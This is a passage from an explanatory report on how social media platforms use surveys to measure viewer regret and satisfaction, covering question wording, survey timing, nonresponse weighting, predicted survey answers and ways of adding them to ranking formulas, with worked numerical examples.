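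Such reports can also reveal kinds of bad recommendations that survey designers didn't think to ask about, and a disturbing video is worth knowing about even if such videos are rare. Researchers can compare groups of volunteers as well, for example by randomly assigning them different controls, though the results may not hold for people who would never have signed up.

### What each method counts as regret

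The 2 a.m. viewer would look different in each of these studies.

| Method | What counts as regret | What it might record for the 2 a.m. viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt on closing the app (Ahmed and colleagues) | A high rating for the session just ended | Strong regret, because she stayed far longer than she meant to |
| Evening review of screenshots (Guo and colleagues) | A high rating after a look back at the session | Regret coloured by a tired day at work |
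| Time limits (Allcott and colleagues) | Use she would prevent in advance | A midnight limit for weeknights, if she expects it to happen again |
| Price of everyone leaving (Bursztyn and colleagues) | A preference that the app did not exist | Nothing, if she likes the app and only dislikes the hour |
| Volunteer reports (Mozilla) | A single video bad enough to flag | Nothing, since she liked the clips |

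### Memory, mood and guilt

Researchers disagree about when to ask people about regret. Ahmed and colleagues asked immediately, while Guo and colleagues waited until the evening, partly because regret involves comparing what one did with what one might have done, which takes some thought. People remember their phone use poorly after a delay, but the screenshots reduce this problem. Ahmed and colleagues found no relation between regret and the delay before someone answered, but they had discarded answers that came more than an hour late, so their result provides little evidence about how people judge a session the next morning.

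Memory may distort reports of intentions more than reports of regret. Ahmed and colleagues asked people after a session how long they had meant to stay, in the same short survey that asked about regret. Someone who feels bad about a session may decide that she never meant to stay so long, which would inflate the correlation of 0.48. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about intentions first. People who opened an app to communicate and then drifted into other things regretted it barely more than those who only communicated (averages of 3.02 and 2.87 out of 7). Sessions begun for browsing averaged 3.95. The two studies don't contradict each other, because one measured intended time and the other intended activity. But showing that overrunning causes regret would require at least a study that records the intended time in advance.

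Asking first can also bias the results, because people who have just said why they opened Instagram may use it more deliberately than usual.

Mood could distort any of these ratings. Several of Lukoff and colleagues' participants reached for their phones when they were bored, tired or upset, and people in that state may judge whatever they do harshly, so a low rating may reflect their earlier mood rather than the app. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, about 80% of the variation in regret was between sessions of the same person. A few gloomy people therefore can't have produced most of it, but changes in each person's mood from one session to the next might have. Lukoff and colleagues asked people about their mood but left it out of their model of meaningfulness. A study could account for mood by recording it before each session and comparing sessions that began in the same mood.

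Guilt is harder to remove. LinkedIn's low regret score may mean that people spend their time well there, or only that looking for a job sounds respectable. Rating regret dozens of times a week may also create some of it, though it can also reduce it. One of Lukoff and colleagues' participants said that two weeks of prompts had made her realise how "glued" she was to her phone, while another discovered that he used his more productively than he had thought. Putting money at stake discourages people from professing guilt they don't feel, but it doesn't help with sincere guilt like the wrestling fan's, since she might well pay to be rid of the clips.

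Like ratings of single clips, ratings of whole sessions can miss regret. Half the sessions that Ahmed and colleagues recorded lasted under 1.4 minutes. A person who opened an app for 1.4 minutes 60 times in a day would spend 84 minutes on it, and might regret only the total. Ahmed and colleagues also count a session as over whenever the user switches apps. If the 2 a.m. viewer had stopped at half past midnight to answer a text message, her evening would have counted as two 90-minute sessions, each with its own regret score.

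## Wording, timing and reach of the survey question

Researchers can ask a volunteer several questions about one evening and interview her afterwards, but a platform can usually ask only one question, on a phone screen, of someone who would rather watch the next video. The platform has to choose the question's wording, answer options and timing, and how much of the person's experience it covers, and each choice changes what the answers measure.

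### Words and answer options

Several participants at a workshop reported by Cunningham and colleagues said that the question "Does this post make you angry?" often gets quite different answers from a question about whether the post would anger other people. A football fan who enjoys a rude joke about a rival team could truthfully answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Survey researchers have long used indirect wording because people will attribute to others a feeling they would rather not admit to. The platform therefore cannot tell whether an indirect answer is a guess about other people or reflects the respondent's own feeling.

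That makes indirect wording risky for measuring regret. If a platform asked the wrestling fan whether people waste their time on such clips, she would not have to criticize herself, but she would probably just repeat what the people around her think of wrestling.

Multiple platforms have also tried different wordings to find questions whose answers agreed with their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have said that the company settled on "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can use this method to find an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention. Users would answer sincerely, but the company would have chosen the question knowing which posts their answers would count against.

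The answer options matter as much as the question. Several workshop participants said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Asking whether a clip was "worth your time" sets a low bar, since a ten-second clip only has to be mildly amusing to be worth ten seconds. Suppose everyone finds one clip passable, while half the viewers of another love it and the rest find it passable. If passable is enough for a 5, both clips average 5 and the platform cannot tell from the scores which is better.

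A YouTube survey from 2018 dealt with this by offering mostly positive answers: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". If viewers choose "good" for a passable clip, the clips in the example average 2 and 3.5. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2021) provides experimental evidence from an online labour market, where scales with mostly positive wording substantially lowered ratings and made them much more informative about sellers' quality. The gain may be smaller for videos, because a viewer has less reason than a client to be polite.

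Superlative answer options help a platform find the videos people love, but they leave a single option for everything else. A viewer would have to choose "not good" whether a video was dull, disturbing or one she wished she had never opened. A company that wants to measure regret needs more options at the negative end of the scale.

### Meta's comparison of three questions

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed public comparison of survey questions. The researchers, at Meta, surveyed users of a large social media platform's video feed in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. The question appeared over the feed immediately after a user watched or skipped a video. Some users rated how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", from very unlikely to very likely. Separate surveys asked "To what extent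 does this video match your interests?" and "Was this video worth your time?", and the lowest answer to both was "not at all".

To see how far the questions overlapped, the researchers averaged each user's answers within a type of content and correlated the averages. The return question correlated with worth at 0.63 and with interest at 0.58, so each shared between a third and two-fifths of its variation with the return question. The return question correlated more strongly with worth (0.69) than with interest (0.55) for videos about motivation, learning and do-it-yourself, while interest (0.65) was ahead of worth (0.51) for celebrities, technology and fashion. People may come back for a plumbing tutorial because it was useful, and for celebrity news because they follow the celebrity.

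The researchers then trained a model to predict whether a person would return the next day. The baseline model used 28 days of past activity, same-day activity, what the person did with the video, its topic and the person's demographics, but no survey answers. The table gives the share of correct predictions after adding an answer to each question. The last column covers people with little past activity, whose behaviour gives the model less information.

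| Answer added to the model | Number of answers | Correct, all users | Correct, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likelihood of returning | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Match with interests | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Worth your time | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |

Using the return question reduced wrong predictions from 220 to 170 per thousand. Neither of the other questions produced a statistically significant improvement. For people with little history, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

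### Choosing a question because it predicts retention

This result follows partly from the wording. Bakhshi and colleagues drew on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that intentions strongly predict behaviour. They asked people whether they would come back, then scored the question by whether those people did. The other two questions did not ask for a forecast. Their failure here means that they add little to the data the platform already has for predicting a visit the next day. They could still be good measures of whether a video was worth watching.

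The 2 a.m. viewer, asked at half past midnight how likely she is to return the next day, would correctly answer "very likely", because she opens the app every evening. Suppose she also said at breakfast that the clips had not been worth her time, then returned that night as usual. Her breakfast answer would not help predict next-day return, but it would show a gap between what she does and what she thinks of it. Behavioural data cannot reveal that gap, which is the best reason to survey her. A company that keeps only the questions that predict retention will discard evidence of regret from people who come back.

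A company that wants retention can reasonably choose the return question, but one day is a short test even for that purpose, because people may put up with worthless videos for months before they leave. Platforms at the workshop reported that the link between item-level surveys and long-term retention depended on the wording, the period, and whether they counted views or sessions. Bakhshi and colleagues claim only short-run effects, based on this test and a 14-day ranking experiment.

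Changing "How likely are you to return?" to "Would you like to return?" would bring the question closer to measuring endorsement, because people can expect to return out of a habit they dislike. When Meta's researchers interviewed eight people before the survey, participants understood the return question as being about future behaviour, so the survey answers are probably predictions rather than wishes.

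A platform could also ask people to predict their own judgement, for example whether they will be glad tomorrow that they watched something. There is some evidence from films that people are good at this. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) compares members' predicted ratings of films with the ratings they later gave. When at least 30 days separated the two, the correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a standard recommendation method. After six months, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.37.

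Members' guesses about how much they would like a film were less useful for ranking one person's films. With a gap of at least 30 days, the guesses put films in the right order 67% of the time, compared with 69% for the standard method. At 90 days the algorithms were ahead, though only 27 members had enough ratings to compare. Someone guessing how much she will like a film is also calmer than someone watching her fortieth clip. In the phone-use experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, people underestimated even their own future phone use, so forecasts of regret would need to be checked against what people say the next day.

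### The moment of asking

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, surveys people while the video is still playing. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a line at the bottom of the player with the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" and the answers "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain". The question appears once the viewer has watched seven seconds or half the video, and the viewer can answer with one tap. The designers wanted to record the experience itself, and included "uncertain" so that people without a clear opinion would not have to invent one.

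This timing suits measuring boredom and irritation, which people notice straight away. But seven seconds is 4% of a three-minute video. A viewer may tap "satisfied" during a good opening and have no chance to report that the ending didn't deliver what the title promised. Someone who swipes away from a long video after five seconds never sees the question, so the platform has to infer her opinion from the swipe.

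Li and colleagues checked the answers against behaviour. Users engaged more than they did on average with videos they called satisfying, and less with videos they called unsatisfying. This suggests that people do not answer at random. It also means that the company could have guessed many of the answers from engagement, so the survey adds value where the answers and engagement disagree.

Meta shows its survey overlay after a video ends or is skipped, so responses can reflect a disappointing ending as well as a bad start. This timing works well for detecting regret about one video but not about a whole session, since someone still watching at 2 a.m. would probably answer favourably after every clip, even if they later regretted the session.

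Some platforms ask about a session at the start of the next one. By then, a user who watched 60 clips the night before has been through a tired morning and can judge the evening as a whole, including its length. But her one answer covers all 60 clips, so the company cannot tell which to demote. Perhaps it should demote none of them, because she regretted the lack of a stopping point. The company would have to compare many sessions to find out what the regretted ones have in common.

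Asking the question at the next session leaves out anyone who does not return, including people whose regret was strong enough to make them delete the app. The delay between the visit and the question also varies. A heavy user may return in ten minutes, before she has had time to regret anything, while an occasional user may return after a week and remember little of the last visit. Sending the question to everyone in the sample the next morning would avoid both problems, provided that people answered it.

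Surveys sent days after use can cover habits. POPROX, an academic research platform, emails subscribers a personalised daily newsletter of Associated Press articles and a short weekly survey, which asks about one newsletter in some weeks and the whole past week's in others. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) explains that many subscribers read only the headlines, so clicks reveal little about their satisfaction. Over a week, a subscriber can notice that she dreads the newsletter or has learned something from it, though she will have forgotten most of the articles.

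Very few POPROX subscribers answered the weekly surveys. Higley and colleagues also found little or no published research on how people's experience of a recommender changes over time, including how long a change takes to have an effect. Platforms therefore have little evidence for choosing a delay of a day over a week. They could get some by randomizing the delay. If people surveyed the next morning rated similar sessions lower than people surveyed immediately, the difference, after adjusting for who answered, would show how much dissatisfaction an immediate survey misses.

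### Meta's survey of bad experiences

A user-level survey can ask about a whole week without naming any post. Meta's main instrument of this kind was TRIPS, the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey, which covered Facebook and Instagram. "Integrity problems" is the company's term for things like bullying, nudity, hate speech, fake accounts and misleading content. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later worked as a consultant at Instagram, gave the US Senate a set of company pages describing it. According to Béjar's *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023), TRIPS produced three figures for each problem:

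- **Perceived reach:** the percentage of people who had seen or experienced the problem in the last seven days.
- **Reputational reach:** the percentage who had heard about it from others or in the news.
- **Intensity:** how bad the experience was, which the survey asked only of people who reported having it.

People could answer "Yes, during the last 7 days", "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "No". Meta reported only the first answer but included the second to reduce over-reporting. Without the second option, someone who was bullied three weeks ago may well answer yes for the past week because she wants to mention the bullying.

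Meta also measured prevalence, the share of views that went to content breaking its rules. Prevalence can differ widely from survey results. In a 2021 email to Mark Zuckerberg, Béjar wrote that his 16-year-old daughter had posted about cars and received a comment telling her to "get back to the kitchen". The comment upset her but broke no rule, so it would not count towards prevalence, though she could report it in a survey. It also helps to measure how many people have a bad experience separately from how severe it is. In a 2020 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe but no less common.

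In 2021 Instagram ran a broader survey with the same answer options, the *Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) Survey*, which covered 22 issues and became public as a court exhibit in 2024. The company sent it to ordinary users and to a holdout group that had not received the previous half-year's product changes. The samples were large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Users with the changes reported fewer disturbing images and less trouble posting than the holdout group, but more worry about how Instagram used their data.

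Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (2026). Instagram's finding that 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one issue in the past week does need careful interpretation, because the issues included app crashes and too many adverts. The figure also understates how many respondents had experienced any of the 22 issues, since each answered questions about only five.

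Béjar wrote in his email that 21.8% of 13- to 15-year-olds had been bullied in the past week. He explained in later notes that this was a percentage of the teenagers who had reported at least one issue. Since 54.1% of that age group had done so, the share of all 13- to 15-year-olds would be about 12%.

These problems matter less when a company compares two randomly assigned groups. If people in both groups exaggerate to the same extent, the exaggeration cannot create a difference between them. Mosseri's objection is therefore stronger against a headline percentage than against using such surveys in experiments.

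### Why wellbeing scores rarely move

Questions about specific experiences respond to product changes more often than questions about life in general. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general wellbeing did not change. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in wellbeing between users with the new ranking and a six-month holdout group. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction with Facebook itself rose by only 0.5%. An internal document from 2020 called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

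Ranking changes seldom move wellbeing by as much as 0.05 standard deviations, which on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 would be 0.075 points, as if one person in thirteen had raised her answer by a single point. A standard formula gives the number of answers a company needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations:

Answers needed in each group ≈ 15.7 / d²

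Reliably detecting a standardized difference of d = 0.05 requires about 6,300 respondents per group, and d = 0.01 requires 157,000. If Facebook's 100,000 respondents were evenly divided between two groups, the survey could reliably detect a difference of about 0.018. Its null result is decent evidence that the new ranking had at most a very small average effect over the period, compared with the old one.

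One reading is that ranking has little influence on how people's lives are going. Health, money and family matter more, and people whose feeds are reordered still spend their evenings on the same app. The experiments fit this reading, since narrow measures sometimes change when broad ones don't. One platform at the workshop said that "a narrow scope works", meaning that it is possible to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but hard to raise general wellbeing.

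An average can hide a large effect on a few people. A change of 0.02 standard deviations across all users could be 0.2 for a tenth of them and zero for the rest. Diet videos, for example, may harm someone with an eating disorder but not most viewers. Several platforms often saw large differences by country, age or frequency of use, while others thought most ranking changes affected groups about equally. A company can check for such differences only if it has enough survey answers from the group in question, and a tenth of the users would supply only about a tenth of the answers.

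The experiments also cannot detect any effect that reaches both groups equally. Suppose a new ranking rewards angry headlines and publishers respond by writing more of them. Users in the holdout group read the same publishers, so their feeds become angrier too. Cunningham and colleagues give this limitation as a reason not to treat null results as proof that platforms have no effect on wellbeing. Both groups also use the platform, so the experiments cannot show what life would be like without it.

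Six months may also be too short to detect an effect on wellbeing. Facebook's feed with fewer quality terms looked better after a month but worse after two years, and lost sleep could also take a long time to affect how someone rates her life. This remains a conjecture until companies run longer tests. It also cannot be used to explain away every null result, because a wellbeing effect that never appears in any experiment cannot be distinguished from no effect.

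A platform can measure regret without waiting for wellbeing to change. None of the 22 questions in Instagram's survey asked whether people had stayed longer than they wanted to, but a company could add one with the same three answer options and seven-day window. If 30% of users said yes, the company would need about 33,000 answers in each group to detect a fall of one percentage point. Someone watching clips at 2 a.m. could answer yes to that question even if she gave every clip five stars and reported that the conditions of her life were excellent.

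## Predicting the answers of people who were never asked

Li and colleagues report that Kuaishou shows its satisfaction question on about 0.5% of video views and that users answer fewer than 2% of the questions they see, which works out at less than one answer per 10,000 views. Someone who watches 60 clips a night watches almost 22,000 in a year and would answer about two questionnaires in that time. Google's response rate is also about 2%. Neither company can simply ask far more often, because every question interrupts people who came to watch videos.

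Platforms use the few survey answers they have to train a model that predicts the missing ones. Statisticians call this imputation. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) describes such a model at Google. Its inputs cover the user (recent activity, favourite topics, location), the item (topic, age, popularity) and the context (device, time of day). A neural network uses these inputs to predict a rating, and it is trained to match the ratings people gave as closely as possible. Once trained, it can predict a rating for any user and any item.

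### Satisfied users answer more often

The model is trained only on answers from people who responded, and they may differ from those who didn't. In Google's data, groups with higher average ratings also had higher response rates. The comparison is between groups because nobody knows how a person who ignored the survey would have rated. If people who rarely answer are less satisfied, a model trained on the raw answers will overestimate their satisfaction.

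Suppose Google surveys two groups of equal size, with response rates and ratings roughly in the range it found.

| Group | Surveys shown | Answers | Average rating | Weight per answer | Weighted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 300 (3%) | 4.75 | 33.3 | 10,000 |
| B | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 3.75 | 100 | 10,000 |

The average of the 400 answers is 4.5, because three-quarters of them come from Group A. But the groups are the same size, so the average for everyone surveyed should be 4.25. Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each answer by the probability that the person would respond. An answer from Group A counts 1/0.03 = 33.3 times and one from Group B counts 100 times, which gives the groups equal influence and brings the average to 4.25.

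Google applies the same weights to the model's errors during training:

Weighted loss = Σ (1/p) × ℓ(s, ŝ)

The sum runs over the surveys that people answered. Here s is the rating, ŝ is the model's prediction, ℓ is a penalty that grows with the gap between them, and p is the probability that this user would answer a survey about this item in this context. Each survey has probability p of being included in the sum, where its penalty is multiplied by 1/p, so its expected contribution is p × (1/p) × ℓ = ℓ, the same as if everybody answered.

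A model that could tell the two groups apart perfectly would learn to predict 4.75 for one and 3.75 for the other even without weights. The weights matter when the model can't tell them apart perfectly, because unweighted training then pulls its predictions toward the scores of whichever group answers more.

The company doesn't know p, so it has to estimate that too. Google gave its network a second output, or "head", which predicts whether a user will answer and is trained on every survey shown, including ignored ones. A model could be right 98% of the time by always predicting that the user won't answer. To prevent this, the researchers trained the second head on equal numbers of answered and ignored surveys, then scaled its predictions back to the true response rate.

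In an A/B test, ranking with the weighted model significantly reduced unsatisfying engagement overall. The reduction was much larger in groups with low response rates, while unsatisfying engagement rose slightly in the groups with the highest response rates. This pattern would be expected if weighting made the model more accurate for people who rarely answer surveys and slightly less accurate for those who often do.

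Google surveys its users uniformly, so p depends only on who chooses to answer. Kuaishou also selects which users and videos get a questionnaire, so its weights have to correct for that selection too. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *SAQRec*, tested Kuaishou's weights by removing them. In each trial, their system ranked the video a user had clicked next against 99 random ones. It put the right video first in 36.4% of trials with the weights and 35.2% without, a modest gain in predicting clicks, not satisfaction. The data also came only from users who had answered questionnaires, so the test can't show whether weighting helps with people who never answer.

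### Limiting the weights

Weighting can give one person too much influence. If a user has a 0.1% chance of answering and taps "dissatisfied" by accident, her mistake counts 1,000 times. Companies therefore limit the weights, which is called clipping. Zhang and colleagues replace the weight 1/p with 1/max(p, M), where p is the user's probability of answering and M is a minimum they choose. Google set its limits at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted response rate, so about half of the surveys it showed fell outside them.

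Clipping makes the estimates more stable but restores some of the bias. If the company in the example set M at 2%, each answer from Group B would count 50 times instead of 100, and the corrected average would be 4.42, losing two-thirds of the correction. The best limit depends on how many answers the company has, since a single mistaken tap matters less among a hundred thousand answers than among a few hundred.

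### What weighting cannot correct

Inverse propensity weighting assumes that the platform has measured everything that affects both how satisfied people are and whether they answer. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It fails if, among people with identical records, the unhappy ones are more likely to ignore the survey.

Suppose 10,000 people look the same in the company's data. Half would rate a video 5 and half would rate it 1, so the true average is 3. If 3% of the satisfied half answer but only 1% of the dissatisfied half do, the company receives 150 fives and 50 ones. It estimates a 2% response rate for everyone and therefore weights every answer equally, so its corrected average is 4. The company might miss the 2 a.m. viewer in this way if she swipes the question away because she is annoyed with herself for still being awake, while someone with the same viewing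 history who doesn't have to get up early taps "satisfied".

The method also requires everyone to have some chance of answering. People who swipe away before Kuaishou's question appears have no chance, so weighting cannot make the results represent them.

Nonresponse can bias even a randomized experiment, because a new version of a product can change who answers the survey. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (Yildiz, Safyan and Harper, 2019) simulated 5,000 A/B tests with 10,000 users each. The new version had no effect on anyone's satisfaction, but it raised the response rate from 9% to 15%, and the extra answers came disproportionately from satisfied users. Comparing the two groups' answers without correcting for this showed a false gain of about 7 percentage points in the share of satisfied users.

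Inverse propensity weighting reduced the false gain only to 5.7 points, even though the Google researchers let it use both of the factors that determined satisfaction and response. The proof that weighting works assumes the true response probabilities are known, but a company can only estimate them. Another method, outcome regression, predicts the missing answers directly. Its errors nearly cancelled out over thousands of tests, but in a single test it was typically wrong by 6.1 points. Even the best method for a single test was typically wrong by 2.9 points. These figures depend on how the simulation generated its users, so they aren't estimates of the error in any real survey. They do show that a company can apply a standard correction with good data and still launch a product because of a false improvement.

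Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues note that the ideal solution would be to make everybody answer. A company can't do that, but it could pay a small random sample of users enough that most of them answer, and compare their ratings with the weighted ratings from its ordinary survey. A large difference would suggest that the weights didn't fully correct for differences between people who answer the ordinary survey and people who don't.

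### Rewarding satisfied watching

Even a perfect correction for non-response would be of little use if the company could already predict people's answers from watch time. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, tested this with more than two million surveyed interactions on a large Google platform. They compared each rating with the completion ratio, the share of the item that the user got through. Higher ratings went with higher completion on average, but people who completed the same share of an item gave very different ratings. Completion is only one kind of behaviour, so a fuller record of what users did would explain some of the difference.

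The researchers then built predicted satisfaction into a reinforcement learning recommender, which tries recommendations, receives a numerical reward for each and shifts towards those with higher rewards. They had presented the method at a 2021 workshop in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*. The recommender nominates candidates at the first stage of the ranking pipeline, and a later model ranks them.

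One part of the network reads the user's history in order, including what she watched and for how long, and combines it with the time of day and her device into a list of numbers that the researchers call the user state. The network also has a list of numbers for each item. A "policy head" uses these lists to choose what to recommend, and an "imputation head" uses them to estimate the probability that the user would give an item four or five stars.

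Only about one in several thousand interactions comes with a survey answer, so the researchers used a stopped gradient to keep those few answers from disturbing what the network had learned from everything else. Normally, when a network makes an error, training adjusts every part that contributed to it. With the stopped gradient, an error in predicting a survey answer changes only the imputation head, not the shared description of users and items. The imputation head therefore has to work with descriptions learned by training the policy head.

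Most of the answers were favourable, so a model could score well by predicting that everyone was satisfied. To prevent this, the researchers counted low ratings three or five times as heavily in training. They then rescaled the predictions to match the mix of answers received. Unlike inverse propensity weighting, this does not correct for differences in who answers, so the predictions will be too optimistic if unhappy people answer less often.

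The reward combines the prediction with engagement:

Reward = engagement × probability of satisfaction, if that probability is above 0.75; otherwise 0

The threshold matters a great deal. Two invented clips show why, with engagement measured in minutes watched.

| Clip | Minutes watched | Probability of satisfaction | Reward without threshold | Reward with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair tutorial | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
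| Celebrity gossip | 6 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 0 |

Without the threshold, the gossip clip still ranks higher because people watch it for longer. In Google's live tests, simple multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement, while using the threshold did both.

The main experiment ran for over a month and compared this reward with one based only on engagement. Engagement that a separate model classed as satisfying rose by 0.23%, and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%, both statistically significant. Five-star survey answers rose by 0.48%, while one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. For example, a 10% share of one- and two-star answers would have fallen to about 9.8%. Likes rose by 0.53%, dislikes fell by 1.11% and dismissals fell by 3.03%.

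These effects are small, but the researchers changed only one of several systems that select candidates and left the final ranking model as it was. They had not trained the satisfaction model on likes or dislikes, so the results for those can't simply reflect that model's errors. The main figures for satisfying engagement are less independent of it. They come from a model with different inputs and a different design, but that model also predicted survey answers, so it could be wrong in the same way if unhappy people never answer.

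The reward also still increases with the amount watched. Ten satisfying clips produce about ten times the reward of one, whether the user watches them at 9 p.m. or 1:30 a.m. If the system predicted that a viewer at 2 a.m. would give each clip five stars, it would be rewarded for keeping her watching.

### How accurate the predictions are

One platform at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with actual answers, though it could sometimes do better. At that correlation, the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in the answers. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the clip with the higher predicted score would get the higher rating in only about 56% of pairs.

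Weak predictions can still help when a platform makes millions of them. Under the same assumption, the 10% of clips with the highest predicted ratings would have actual ratings averaging 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, or about a third of a star if the standard deviation were one star. This gain is from a single round of selection, and later rounds may do worse if publishers learn what the model rewards.

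Some of the prediction error arises because people answer inconsistently. A person might give the same video four stars on Monday and three on Tuesday, and no model could predict both. Platforms also survey people mostly about items that the ranking has already chosen for them, which leaves out many of the cases that are easiest to predict, such as a video in a language the user doesn't speak. The correlation could therefore be 0.2 among the chosen items but higher across all available items.

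Other companies report accuracy in ways that are hard to compare with a correlation. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether a viewer will say a video matches her interests. The model was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the company's earlier rule of thumb. Viewers agreed that 63.2% of the videos it labelled as matches were a match.

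An average can also hide where a model fails. Several platforms at the workshop found that the same model's performance varied by subject, such as between cats and politics, and by user. They suggested collecting extra answers where it did badly. A model can also estimate its own uncertainty. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) describes a short-video ranking system that represents each prediction as a bell curve centred on the predicted satisfaction, with a wider curve when the model is less sure. The change brought its ranking closer to users' questionnaire answers.

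Stray and colleagues warn that predicted answers are only proxies and that platforms must keep checking them against real ones. YouTube does this by keeping some survey answers out of the training data and testing the model on them. This test would reveal an outdated model, but it only includes answers from people willing to give them, so a model could keep passing while being wrong about people who don't respond to surveys.

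### Whether a predicted answer is more than engagement

Platforms turned to surveys for evidence that behaviour could not provide, but the models that predict survey answers rely largely on behaviour. Meta's model uses the main ranking model's existing predictions of what a viewer will do as inputs, and Google's represents users by their viewing histories. A sceptic could say that the predicted survey answers are still a measure of engagement.

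A model trained on survey answers learns how behaviour relates to satisfaction. Suppose people watch repair tutorials and videos with misleading titles for equally long, but give the tutorials five stars and the misleading videos two. A model trained on watch time would rate both the same, while one trained on the answers would rate the misleading videos lower for everybody, including people who have never been surveyed. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues found that which item a user had watched predicted their rating better than how long they had spent on it, and that combining the two worked better still. Their live experiment is stronger evidence, because it compared their system with one that rewarded engagement alone, and actual survey answers improved.

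The model can't recover disagreement between people whose records look alike. If two viewers have the same history and finish the same video, but one would rate it 5 and the other 2, the model must predict the same score for both. A survey would have revealed the difference. Better behavioural data might too, but not if the viewers differ only in what they think of the video.

To predict regret about a session, a model needs survey answers about whole sessions, including from people who regretted them. With those answers, the time of day and the viewer's recent history, it could learn that people who watch until 2 a.m. usually wish they had stopped earlier. The platform could then act on this for a viewer it had never surveyed. A model trained on answers about single clips would instead predict five stars for that viewer's sixtieth clip, even if she would regret the session.

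Prediction can also apply one group's judgement to people who don't share it. If most of the wrestling fans who answer a survey are embarrassed and call the clips a waste of time, the model will predict the same answer for a fan who isn't embarrassed, and she will see fewer of the clips she likes. Her own answers would correct the prediction, but if she watches 60 clips a night, she is surveyed only about twice a year.

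## Adding predicted answers to a ranking formula

A predicted survey answer has no effect on what people see until it changes the order of their clips. The simplest way to make it do so is to give it a term of its own in the value function. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok does this:

Final score = Σ wᵢ × P(survey answer i) + other scores

The other scores are the usual predictions, such as the chance of a like or a follow, and each wᵢ is the weight on one predicted answer. TikTok asks some users whether they liked a video they just watched. It asks others whether a video is suitable for the platform, and anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" then picks a reason, such as hateful or sexually suggestive content. The model estimates the probability of each unfavourable answer, so the weights on those answers are presumably negative.

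The predicted chance of a favourable answer would have a positive weight. The simplified formula at the start gave one invented clip a score of 2.26. Say a repair tutorial scores 1.90. The survey model predicts a 40% chance that the viewer would call the first clip worth their time, and a 70% chance for the tutorial. With a weight of 1 on that prediction, the first clip still ranks first, by 2.66 to 2.60. With a weight of 2, the tutorial ranks first, by 3.30 to 3.06.

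The weight determines how much predicted satisfaction counts relative to engagement. At a weight of 2, raising predicted satisfaction by ten percentage points adds 0.2 to the score, as much as raising the chance of a share by two percentage points. Only differences between clips affect the ranking. If the model had predicted 68% for the first clip and 70% for the tutorial, the tutorial would need a weight above 18 to rank higher. This problem arises in practice because most people give favourable answers and weak models tend to make similar predictions for every clip.

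Adding the terms also lets a clip with a very low predicted answer rank well if its expected watch time is high enough. *Uncertainty as Remedy* mentions that platforms have used weighted products as well. In a product, a satisfaction score near zero pulls the total down even when expected watch time is high. Google's reward-shaping experiment multiplied the two and added a cut-off.

Nobody has a reliable method for choosing the weights. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a full ranking formula often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments, and finding the weights that maximize long-term retention would take many large, long experiments. Analysing past data is easier but can give wrong answers, because people who see more satisfying clips may differ from other users in ways the company hasn't recorded.

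### A boost above 0.76 and a demotion below 0.38

Meta took a more cautious approach with its question about how likely people were to return for similar posts. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to estimate the probability, p, that someone would answer "likely" or "very likely" as opposed to "unlikely" or "very unlikely". They left neutral answers out of the training data because including them made the model worse at telling the two sides apart. The ranking system then adjusts each video's existing score:

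- If p is above 0.76, it adds a fixed boost, α.
- If p is between 0.38 and 0.76, it changes nothing.
- If p is below 0.38, it subtracts β × (0.38 − p).

Meta tunes α and β but has not published their values. With an invented α of 0.2 and β of 0.5, the rule works like this:

| Predicted probability (p) | Change in score |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.20 |
| 0.77 | +0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −0.04 |
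| 0.10 | −0.14 |

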